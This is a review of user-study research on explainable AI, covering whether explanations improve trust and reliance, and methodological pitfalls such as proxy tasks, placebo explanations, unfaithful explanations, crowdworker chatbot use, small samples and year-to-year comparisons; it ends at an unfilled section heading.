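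Results still vary with the type of data and the user's expertise. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), the 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found explainable AI more effective for text than for data in tables. A reader can judge whether highlighted words in a review matter, but a ranking of table columns may mean little to someone who does not know the data. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of how people evaluate tutors' feedback, cites evidence that non-experts are more prone to over-reliance because they are less able to judge whether an answer is correct.

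Haag proposes a more general account based on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people solve a problem better when the form of the information suits the task. A counterfactual might suit an applicant who wants to know what to change, but a radiologist may need to know where in the image to look. When the form does not fit, the effort of translating it can cancel the benefit. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that mark important features, give counterfactuals or show examples, as the theory would predict if none of these forms is best for every task. But the same result would appear if the form made no difference, and few of the studies considered how well the explanation suited the task.

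With a few exceptions, the explanations tested so far seem to have had much the same small effect, rather than large benefits and large harms that cancel out in the average. When Haag removed five unusual results from the comparison of explained and unexplained AI, the share of variation that reflected real differences between studies fell from 50 to 15 percent, while the average effect stayed at about 0.10.

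### Ratings of explanations written by language models

Most of the explanations in Haag's analysis were charts, highlights or examples. Language models can put the same information into fluent sentences, which users find easier to follow. In November 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel published *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, a preregistered experiment that tested this. They took seven existing visualizations, such as a heatmap over a circuit board and a chart of the factors behind a patient's predicted risk of death. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that can read images, wrote a short text for each, describing what the AI did, how to read the picture, what it showed in this case and what that meant in practice.

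The researchers recruited 128 participants through Prolific. Everyone saw all seven visualizations twice, once without the text and once with it, and about half started with the text. Each time, they rated two statements on a five-point scale, one that they understood how the model worked and one that they trusted its prediction.

| | Without text | With text | Difference | Effect size (in standard deviations of the change) |
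|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Perceived understanding rose for all seven visualizations, and participants who rarely used XAI tools gained the most. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed every check for attention and honesty, but the results for those 75 were almost the same. An earlier run with 63 people and texts from an older model, GPT-4o, produced similar gains.

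The researchers then used a mediation analysis to test whether people trusted the predictions more because they felt they understood the model better. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point of perceived understanding was associated with 0.682 more points of trust. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.239 (95 percent confidence interval 0.115 to 0.380). That accounts for nearly all of the 0.255-point total rise in trust, and the remaining 0.016 was not significantly different from zero.

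This pattern fits the IHMC model, in which understanding leads to trust, but it is weak evidence for it. The experiment measured only perceptions, since participants made no decisions and took no test of understanding. They also rated both statements on the same occasion, so a text that made a good impression could have raised both ratings. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding.

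The texts also contained more than explanations, because the researchers had instructed the model to present the visualizations as support for human decisions and to mention improvements in accuracy where a source study reported them. The text about the circuit board included the claim that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. That visualization had one of the two largest gains in trust, and the favorable statistic could have produced some of that gain.

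### Reliance on right and wrong answers

An experiment can show whether fluent explanations lead to warranted trust only if some answers are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both an explanation and links.

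The explanations were facts and arguments that ChatGPT wrote to support the right or wrong answer. They justified the answer and were not presented as descriptions of how the model reached it, so faithfulness was not relevant. Most explanations people get from chatbots are of this kind.

The first two columns below show how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two combine these rates into overall accuracy, first for the experiment and then for an imaginary model that is right 90 percent of the time.

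| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Accuracy, model right 50% of the time | Accuracy, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, but 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta when a source contradicted it.

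The last column shows why a developer might still prefer explanations. When a model is usually right, getting people to follow it helps overall, because accepting its few mistakes does little harm. Real users might behave differently with a better model, and the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which made Theta's wrong answers unusually plausible. But as with prediction tasks, the apparent value of an explanation depends partly on how often the model is wrong.

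None of this was visible in the participants' ratings. On a seven-point scale, they rated the justification 5.52 on average for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. When Theta was wrong, an explanation raised their confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.47. A study that collected only ratings, like the one by Truss and colleagues, would have found that explanations succeeded whether Theta was right or wrong.

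Inconsistencies in some explanations did help people notice errors. In one explanation, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers with inconsistent explanations than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or none. This result is less certain because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency, and the researchers had not added them deliberately. The benefit is also limited, since users would get fewer of these clues from a model that made fewer such mistakes.

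*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar problem with language model explanations that varied in persuasiveness. The explanations did not improve average accuracy, and they increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, sometimes more. Persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide.

### Should XAI change its aims?

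Results like these have led some researchers to conclude that the field has the wrong goal. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with about fifty authors, argues that the field should stop trying to earn users' trust by explaining opaque models after the fact. Such explanations usually come from a simpler second model or from scores for each input's importance. If an explanation matched the original model completely, the original would already be understandable and would not need it. Any explanation people do need must therefore be inaccurate to some degree, or of unknown accuracy, so trust that depends on it is poorly founded.

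Their main alternative is verification. Qualified experts would test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify it if it did well. People could then rely on the system because of its record, as they rely on a medicine without knowing how it works. Developers would still study how models work internally to find faults, but would not present the results to users as reasons to trust the output.

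The argument against explanations is weaker than it seems, because an explanation can leave out most of a model and still be accurate about the part that matters to the user. An applicant who learns that the bank refused them because of their income doesn't need a copy of its model. Afroogh and colleagues also treat trust as the main goal of DARPA's program, but DARPA wanted appropriate trust, and a good explanation can make users trust a system less.

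Even if a loan officer knows that a certified system judges 80 percent of loans correctly, she still has to decide whether it is right about the one in front of her. Explanations were supposed to help her decide, but the evidence suggests that they usually don't help much. The sources in the experiment by Kim and colleagues did help, and they fit the critics' proposal well because they let people verify the answer instead of explaining the model.

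Vaccaro and colleagues suggested a different change in 2024. Because explanations had made no significant difference, they advised researchers to focus less on them and more on how people and AI divide the work. Only three of the 106 experiments they analyzed had assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labor was associated with better results than the person alone (p = 0.005) and with better results relative to the person or the AI, whichever did better alone (p = 0.031). These tests were exploratory, like the one for explanations.

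Defenders of XAI reply that researchers have too often given people explanations that did not suit them. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) want explanations to cover the data and the model's quality as well as its output. They compiled 112 questions that domain experts, data analysts and data scientists might ask, and propose that an AI agent answer each group in terms that suit it. An engineer might want to see how the model was trained, while a road safety manager might ask whether the data hold for every type of road. The proposal is not evidence that users would do better with such an agent.

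The best evidence for the reply comes from specialists at work. Truss and colleagues describe experiments by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps helped specialists find manufacturing defects and read medical images. They also cite a radiology study in which a language model's step-by-step explanations led to better diagnoses than its standard output. In these tasks, an expert can check the explanation directly. If a heatmap marks a connector on a circuit board, the inspector can look and see whether it is faulty. *AI Knows Best?* also cites an experiment in which causal explanations helped people recognize when an AI was wrong.

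But expertise alone is not enough. The sleep scorers in the study by Kraft and colleagues accepted many false suggestions, perhaps because experts disagree about arousals and so have no firm standard for checking them. Explanations may help most where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, but nobody has yet tested this across a wide range of tasks.

In its first study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) revealed the AI's prediction and then the explanation in separate stages of the same decision, which shows what each contributed. The paper concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, and that evaluations should measure both how confident people feel and how well they recover from the AI's errors.

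## What can make a user study of explanations misleading?

Some of the disagreement about whether explanations help comes from how researchers test them. The task, the appearance of the explanation, the participants and the statistical analysis can each produce a result that would not hold in real use.

### Tasks that shift people's attention

Many studies have people predict an AI's output, assuming that explanations that help with this proxy task will also help people make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption by using nearly the same explanations for both tasks.

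Participants from Mechanical Turk looked at 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI classified each meal by whether fat made up more than a certain share of its nutrients, and it was right 75 percent of the time. Half the explanations showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar, and the other half listed the main ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation.

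| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: AI's answers predicted | 64% | 64% |
| Decisions: trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A developer who ran only the proxy task would have expected users to prefer the similar meals and to perform equally well with either explanation. When people made their own decisions, they trusted the AI more with ingredient lists, but they caught significantly more of its errors with similar meals. A developer who relied on trust ratings from the decision task would have chosen the worse explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

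They suspect that mental effort explains the difference. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists more demanding, so people judging meals may have been more inclined to skip them.

A follow-up study suggests that interviews can distort behavior in the same way. Eleven people did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. But the group was small, and most were graduate students, who may also have differed from the online workers in other ways.

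These experiments cover one topic and two kinds of explanation, so they don't show that proxy tasks always mislead. Researchers can still use a proxy task to discard weak explanations with little effort, as long as they test the remaining ones on real decisions.

### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

Even a realistic task can hide the effect of an explanation. People don't need the explanation if they can solve the problem themselves, and they can't follow it if the subject is far beyond them. A very accurate AI also leaves little room for an explanation to improve scores. When an AI is right 98 percent of the time, someone who accepts every answer scores 98 percent, and someone who catches half its errors scores only 99 percent.

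In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose their task with this in mind. They took difficult science and mathematics questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges and recruited high school graduates, who knew the basics but could rarely solve the questions. Each participant judged eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they already knew the solution.

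When participants said they knew the solution to a question, they judged 80 percent of the answers correctly without an explanation and between 62 and 79 percent with one, depending on the type of explanation. When they said they could not solve the question, they judged 47 percent correctly without an explanation and between 51 and 59 percent with one. The figures for the first group are rough because few participants knew the solutions. But a study that used only easy questions could have concluded that the same explanations were useless or harmful.

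Researchers can guard against this by first testing the task on people who see no explanations, and adjusting it until they score well above chance and well below perfect. They can also include more AI errors, though this makes the AI less realistic. In a worked example about classifying tumors, Stumpf and colleagues advise including only three errors among 20 images, because experts who see many errors may quickly lose trust. But with only three errors, each expert can catch only zero, one, two or three, so the study needs more experts to produce a precise average.

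### Explanations with nothing in them

People sometimes respond to the presence of a reason more than to its content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, recount a classic psychology experiment in which a stranger with five pages to copy asked to go ahead of people at a library copy machine. Sixty percent agreed when the stranger gave no reason, and 94 percent agreed when the stranger claimed to be in a rush. But 93 percent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gave them no information.

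Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations, such as a statement that the app needed certain details because its algorithm required them. A third saw how the app calculated calories and how certain each recommendation was.

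| | No explanation | Placebo explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebo raised reported trust almost as much as the real explanation did. It may also have changed what people chose, but with ten people per group, a difference of zero versus four people could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 by Fisher's exact test). In a study that compared the real explanation only with no explanation, the effect would have appeared to come from the explanation's content, though any text might have produced it.

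*Beyond Satisfaction* describes a larger experiment in which 189 people learned to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security, the public pension. During practice, one group received only the correct answers. A second group also received placebo explanations, for example that filing at 70 produced the most benefits for this person. A third group received useful explanations, for example that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help. The group with useful explanations was off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. The useful and placebo groups were equally satisfied with the AI.

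People don't always respond better to a placebo explanation than to none. In the Social Security experiment, placebo explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice session than no explanation did. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess which songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none. An explanation that looks strange may even lead people to underrate the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) report that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

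The effect is hard to predict, so researchers need to measure it in each study. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a placebo group to the usual no-explanation condition. The placebo should match the real explanation in length, layout and timing. This mattered in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), which used explanations to teach chess tactics. Each explanation temporarily blurred the rest of the screen, so people without explanations could move faster and with fewer interruptions. The placebo group faced the same interruptions as the group with useful explanations, so comparing those two groups was fairer.

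### Persuasive but unfaithful explanations

An explanation can contain plenty of information and still be wrong about the AI. Users usually can't tell, because they judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them, not by comparing it with the model's calculations. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) concludes that user studies can assess how plausible an explanation is, but not how faithful it is to the model.

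*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) demonstrated the problem using a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The researchers deliberately built the model to use race and gender, which the law students in their study had said it most clearly should not use. It did not use previous jail terms and missed court dates, which the students considered most relevant. The researchers then wrote simplified sets of rules to explain the model and asked 41 of the students whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations.

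| What the student saw | Same prediction as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

The most misleading explanation was also the most persuasive. It reproduced nearly all the model's predictions because other facts about a defendant, such as their zip code, can stand in for race. Each group had only about ten students, but a difference between 9 and 88 percent is too large to dismiss. Three very different sets of rules agreed with the model at least 97 percent of the time, so agreement alone can't show whether an explanation is faithful to the information the model used.

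Language models make the problem more common because they can write a plausible justification for almost any answer. Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of text shown with DeepSeek R1's answers. Some participants saw the reasoning trace R1 generated while working on the question, or a summary of that trace. Others saw arguments that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterward, either for the answer or both for and against it.

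| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Arguments in favor | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Participants gave the best ratings to arguments from a model that had not produced the answer. They found the reasoning trace least helpful, even though it came from the model that had produced the answer. There is evidence, however, that such traces don't reliably describe how a model works. If a study had asked participants only which text explained the AI best, the arguments would have ranked first despite having the weakest connection to the AI.

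Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their data support this better for one-sided arguments than for traces. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but about the same share of wrong ones. They also judged 60.4 percent of all answers correctly, the same share as people who saw arguments for and against. With only 25 people per group, none of these differences is very certain.

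Researchers therefore need to test faithfulness separately from the user study. They can alter the inputs that an explanation names and also those it leaves out. For the bail model, changing only a defendant's race would show that explanations that did not mention race were unfaithful.

Evaluators should also check that similar cases receive similar explanations. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warn about SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each input contributed to an output. Running an approximate version of SHAP twice on the same loan application can produce different lists of important inputs. A participant in a user study typically sees only one of these results and has no reason to doubt it.

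Finally, researchers need to check what a true explanation omits. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a woman she would have received a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less money. This may be true, but the bank didn't tell her that the model would also have approved her if she were a man. She might still rate the explanation as clear, useful and complete.

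### Lay people and specialists

Lay people are a poor substitute for experts if the two groups use explanations differently, and the exam experiment suggests they might. Arguments for and against an answer helped participants who could not solve the question, raising the share of answers they judged correctly from 47 to 57 percent. But participants who said they already knew the solution judged 62 percent correctly with these arguments and 80 percent with no explanation. The figures for knowledgeable participants rest on few answers, but they show how an explanation that helps novices could confuse specialists.

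Researchers sometimes describe participants as experts with little evidence that they are. Lakkaraju and Bastani called their law students domain experts, though only 16 of the original 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and the rest claimed some familiarity. Asking participants to rate their own skill may not help much. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues found no evidence that people who rated themselves as better players performed better. A short knowledge test before the experiment would be more reliable.

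Studies that recruit real specialists have a different problem, which is that they are often small because few specialists have time to take part. The sleep study by Kraft and colleagues had eight scorers, and about half the quantitative healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed had 16 participants or fewer. In a group of eight, one specialist who scores 40 points below the others lowers the average by five points, which is as much as many explanations could be expected to raise it. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each specialist work both with and without explanations on many comparable cases, in varying order. They can also publish each specialist's results so that readers can see whether one person skewed the average.

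### Online workers who hurry or use a chatbot

Online workers are easier to find, but they earn more per hour if they finish quickly. In the proxy experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants took an average of seven minutes to make 24 predictions and answer several questionnaires, which leaves less than 18 seconds for each prediction. The researchers excluded people who failed common-sense questions, such as what color the sky is, but people can pass those and still barely glance at the explanations.

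Paying for accuracy can help if the bonus is designed well. Shymanski and colleagues at first paid a bonus only for chess puzzles that people solved without a mistake, but people stopped trying after their first error, so the researchers switched to a bonus that shrank by 20 percent with each mistake. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgment on top of a fixed three dollars.

Since chatbots became common, researchers also have to check whether answers come from people at all. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms and looked for signs that participants had used a language model. It flagged 8 percent of 50 participants on Prolific (four people) and 83.7 percent of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. The samples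 were small, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance.

Other estimates vary because they count different things. Nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work, according to Stanford's business school, and fewer than 10 percent said they did so very frequently. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* describes an investigation at the Max Planck Institute in which nearly half of respondents copied and pasted answers, which suggests chatbot use but doesn't prove it.

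AI agents that complete whole surveys without a person seem to be much rarer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that they appeared to complete 16 percent of responses on Mechanical Turk. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, puts the rate at 1 percent or less on every other type of platform. His figure comes from Prolific's own comparison of 5,200 participants across ten platforms, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.

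Participants who use chatbots could seriously distort a study of explanations. If participants have to describe how an AI works, a chatbot can write a polished account for someone who learned nothing. In prediction tasks, chatbot use could make explanations look much more helpful than they are. In Hong and Roth's tests, GPT-4's explanations improved people's predictions by two percentage points but a strong language model's by about 15. If 8 percent of participants passed the task to such a model, the apparent benefit would rise from two points to three, and if 83.7 percent did, it would rise to about 13.

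No remedy fully keeps AI-generated answers out of online studies. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* cites evidence that agents can pass standard quality checks. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online reported seeing answers written by language models. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may be missing some. Warning participants not to use chatbots may give them the idea. The evidence favors avoiding Mechanical Turk, which supplied many participants for DARPA's early evaluations. Researchers could also supervise some participants and check whether their results are similar to those of the unsupervised participants.

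### Guessing what the researcher wants

Attentive participants can also distort the results if they guess a study's purpose. Someone who sees the same AI with and without explanations can easily guess that the researchers hope explanations will help, and may give higher ratings to be polite. Truss and colleagues had everyone rate each visualization both with and without added text, so politeness could account for some of the increase in trust they measured. In the loan study by Binns and colleagues, most differences between explanation styles disappeared when each participant saw only one style.

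Showing each person only one version makes the study's purpose less obvious, but it requires more participants. Neutral wording also helps, as does asking people at the end what they thought the study was about. A placebo group adds protection because people given empty explanations have much the same reason to believe they are testing an explained AI as people given real ones.

### Too few participants

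A study with too few people will usually miss a modest effect, such as a standardized difference (Cohen's d) of 0.3. At that size, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person without them about 58 percent of the time. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed is approximately:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from 80 percent power, meaning the study would detect a real effect of this size four times out of five. For d = 0.3, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.09 ≈ 174, or about 175 people per group. Solving the formula for d gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size could detect with the same power.

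| Experiment | People per group | Smallest d detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Diet app (Eiband and colleagues) | 10 | 1.25 |
| Exam questions (Palod and colleagues) | 25 | 0.79 |
| 4-Towers (Anderson and colleagues) | about 31 | 0.71 |
| Social Security (*Beyond Satisfaction*) | 63 | 0.50 |
| Hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | about 100 | 0.40 |
| Needed for a modest effect | 175 | 0.30 |

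None of these experiments had enough people to reliably detect a modest effect, and the typical benefit of explanations may be smaller still. Haag's meta-analysis estimated the average gain from adding explanations to an AI's advice at 0.09 standard deviations, which would take about 1,940 people per group to detect.

A small study can also exaggerate the effects it detects. With 25 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.3, the study has less than a one in five chance of detecting it, and any effect it does detect will look at least about 1.9 times as large as the real one.

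Larger samples are fairly cheap for online studies. Palod and colleagues paid each participant at most five dollars, so two groups of 175 would cost up to $1,750 plus the platform's fees. Studies of specialists need fewer people if each person works both with and without explanations. If scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 87 people instead of 350. Most hospitals could provide far fewer than 87, and a study with eight specialists can reliably detect only effects of about one standard deviation or more.

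Small studies can also mislead when researchers treat a missing difference as proof that two explanations are equally good. In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between 32 people with placebo explanations and 35 with useful ones, and took this as support for their hypothesis that the two were equally satisfying. With so few people, they could easily have missed a real difference. For the Social Security experiment, they used an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, with the limit set at half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the AI passed narrowly (p = 0.048), but satisfaction with the practice session did not.

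### Many outcomes and flexible exclusions

A study of explanations may measure understanding, satisfaction, trust, reliance, speed and accuracy, often each in several ways. If explanations have no effect and a researcher tests ten independent outcomes at the 5 percent significance level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A researcher who reports only the significant results will mislead readers.

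Two measures of the same performance can disagree. In the Social Security test, people who had seen useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than people who had seen none (p = 0.036), but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.073), even though the bonuses depended on those errors. *Beyond Satisfaction* includes both results, but a researcher who reported only one could have reached the opposite conclusion by choosing the other.

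Researchers have similar freedom in deciding which data to exclude. After the chess test, Shymanski and colleagues removed attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This left 208 of 371 attempts and 70 of 97 people. They wanted to keep only genuine attempts, but someone who tries hard and fails to solve a puzzle also leaves an unfinished attempt, and a bad explanation may cause that failure. The group with useful explanations lost 12 of its 37 members, while the placebo group lost 6 of 31.

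Researchers can prevent much of this by preregistering their main outcome, exclusion rules and planned analysis, and by reporting the results with and without exclusions. If they test several outcomes, they can also apply a stricter significance threshold. Under the Holm correction, the smallest of ten p-values must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails.

### Counting answers as if they were people

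Most participants answer many questions, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. For example, someone who knows a lot about food will do well on most of the meals. If researchers treat every answer as independent, they will overestimate how much evidence they have.

Buçinca and colleagues appear to have treated each answer as independent, even though each person gave many, when they tested whether explanations improved decisions. The 65 people who saw the AI's recommendations and explanations were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the 19 who saw only recommendations (p = 0.02). Each person gave 24 answers, for a total of 2,016. The reported test has 2,014 degrees of freedom, which fits the number of answers, not the number of people.

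A standard formula estimates how much this matters:

Effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (answers per person − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the similarity between one person's answers, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Even if ρ were only 0.05, the 2,016 answers would count as about 940 independent ones, and the p-value would rise from 0.02 to about 0.12. The evidence that explanations improved overall accuracy is therefore weaker than the p-value of 0.02 suggests. The comparison between similar meals and ingredient lists does not have this problem, because its test has 64 degrees of freedom for 65 people.

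The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model with a separate baseline for each person, so that dozens of answers from a few strong or weak participants aren't treated as independent observations. Test cases need baselines too, because some are harder than others. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included one for each test case in a study of explained energy forecasts, though its judges were language models rather than people.

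## Can results be compared from one year to the next?

A single study can show whether explanations helped one group of people with one system. A yearly series also gives developers time to fix what failed and test the fix, and it leaves a record of progress, which XAI could use. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas is unsure whether the field has made any meaningful progress, partly because the field lacks agreed definitions and evaluations.

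A yearly score can change for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Between two rounds, developers may retrain the AI or choose a new task, and evaluators may recruit different people. The public also becomes more familiar with AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves, and they rated AI as more reliable over time. Trust in an explained system could rise between evaluations for the same reason.

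### A two-year example

Suppose a team gives people a prediction task two years in a row. Each year, one group sees explanations and another does not. The figures are invented.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Year two | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

The effect of the explanations has halved, but if the team reported only the score with explanations, it could announce a gain of 10 points. Scores without explanations also rose, by 15 points, so something else made the AI easier to predict. Perhaps it makes fewer strange mistakes, so people who expect it to answer as they would are right more often. The new test cases might also be easier, or the participants more used to AI.

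The smaller effect doesn't prove that the explanations got worse, because people had less left to learn from them. In year one, explanations added 10 of the 45 points still available (22 percent), and in year two they added 5 of 30 (17 percent). By this measure, the effect shrank by about a quarter rather than half.

The decline could also be due to chance. Suppose each group has 100 people and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The change in the effect depends on four group averages, so its standard error is √(4 × 15² / 100) = 3 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the five-point decline would run from about −1 to 11, which includes zero. To detect a decline of this size with 80 percent power, the team would need about 280 people per group, or more than 1,100 over the two years. Detecting a five-point effect within one year would take about 280 people in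 total.

### Adding a reference system

These four scores can't show whether the people or the system changed. To find out, the team could keep the year-one system unchanged, including its explanations and test cases, and show it to a random subset of the year-two participants. The middle row below adds invented results for that group.

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Effect of explanations |
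|---|---|---|---|
| Year-one system, year-one participants | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
| Year-one system, year-two participants | 61% | 70% | 9 points |
| Year-two system, year-two participants | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

The first two rows differ only in the people, so the people account for five points of the 10-point rise in the score with explanations. The new system accounts for the other five, and for four of the five points by which the effect of explanations fell. Without the reference system, the team might have credited its redesign with the whole 10-point rise.

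A change in "people" includes anything that affects the sample, such as a new recruitment platform or more participants who secretly use chatbots. The calculation assumes that the year-two participants' advantage is the same with both systems, although experienced users might benefit more from the newer one. If the new system comes with new test cases, the last two rows combine changes in the AI and in the cases, so the team should test both systems on the same cases where the task allows it.

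The reference system must also stay the same. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) warn that companies may update the language models they offer online, which can cause results to drift. A model that evaluators can download and store is a safer reference.

Two studies of the same explanations can disagree. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) reports two studies of trust in one set of healthcare explanations. One version did badly in both studies, but the version that significantly outperformed it was different in each. If these had been two annual evaluations, a developer could have mistaken the disagreement for progress.

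### New participants or returning ones

An evaluator can recruit new people each year or invite the previous participants back. Returning participants make changes easier to detect because each person's new score can be compared with their old one. If the two scores correlate at 0.5, the evaluator needs half as many people each year to detect the same change as with new recruits.

But returning participants have had practice. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that users keep learning, so their mental models and trust can change even when developers don't change the system. Someone who learned in year one when an AI fails might remember it in year two, and the evaluator could wrongly credit a better explanation.

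Some effects of earlier experience may fade between sessions. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) had people help debug a model and varied the order in which they saw correct and wrong explanations. The order affected how often people agreed with the model within a session, but not from one session to the next. This is mildly encouraging for studies with returning participants, although the experiment did not test whether people remembered how the model worked.

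Dropout can change the average rating even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 200 people give a system an average trust rating of 3.5 out of 5, and 60 of them, whose average was only 2.5, don't come back the next year. The other 140 averaged 3.93 in the first year, so if they all repeat their ratings, average trust will seem to have risen by more than 0.4 points. The evaluator can avoid this mistake by comparing the 140 only with their own earlier ratings, but the result will describe only the kind of person who returns.

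It may be best to include both new and returning participants and show both groups the reference system. The new participants' results would show how the public has changed. The difference between the two groups' results would give a rough estimate of the effect of practice, though it would also reflect who chose to return.

### How trust changes with use

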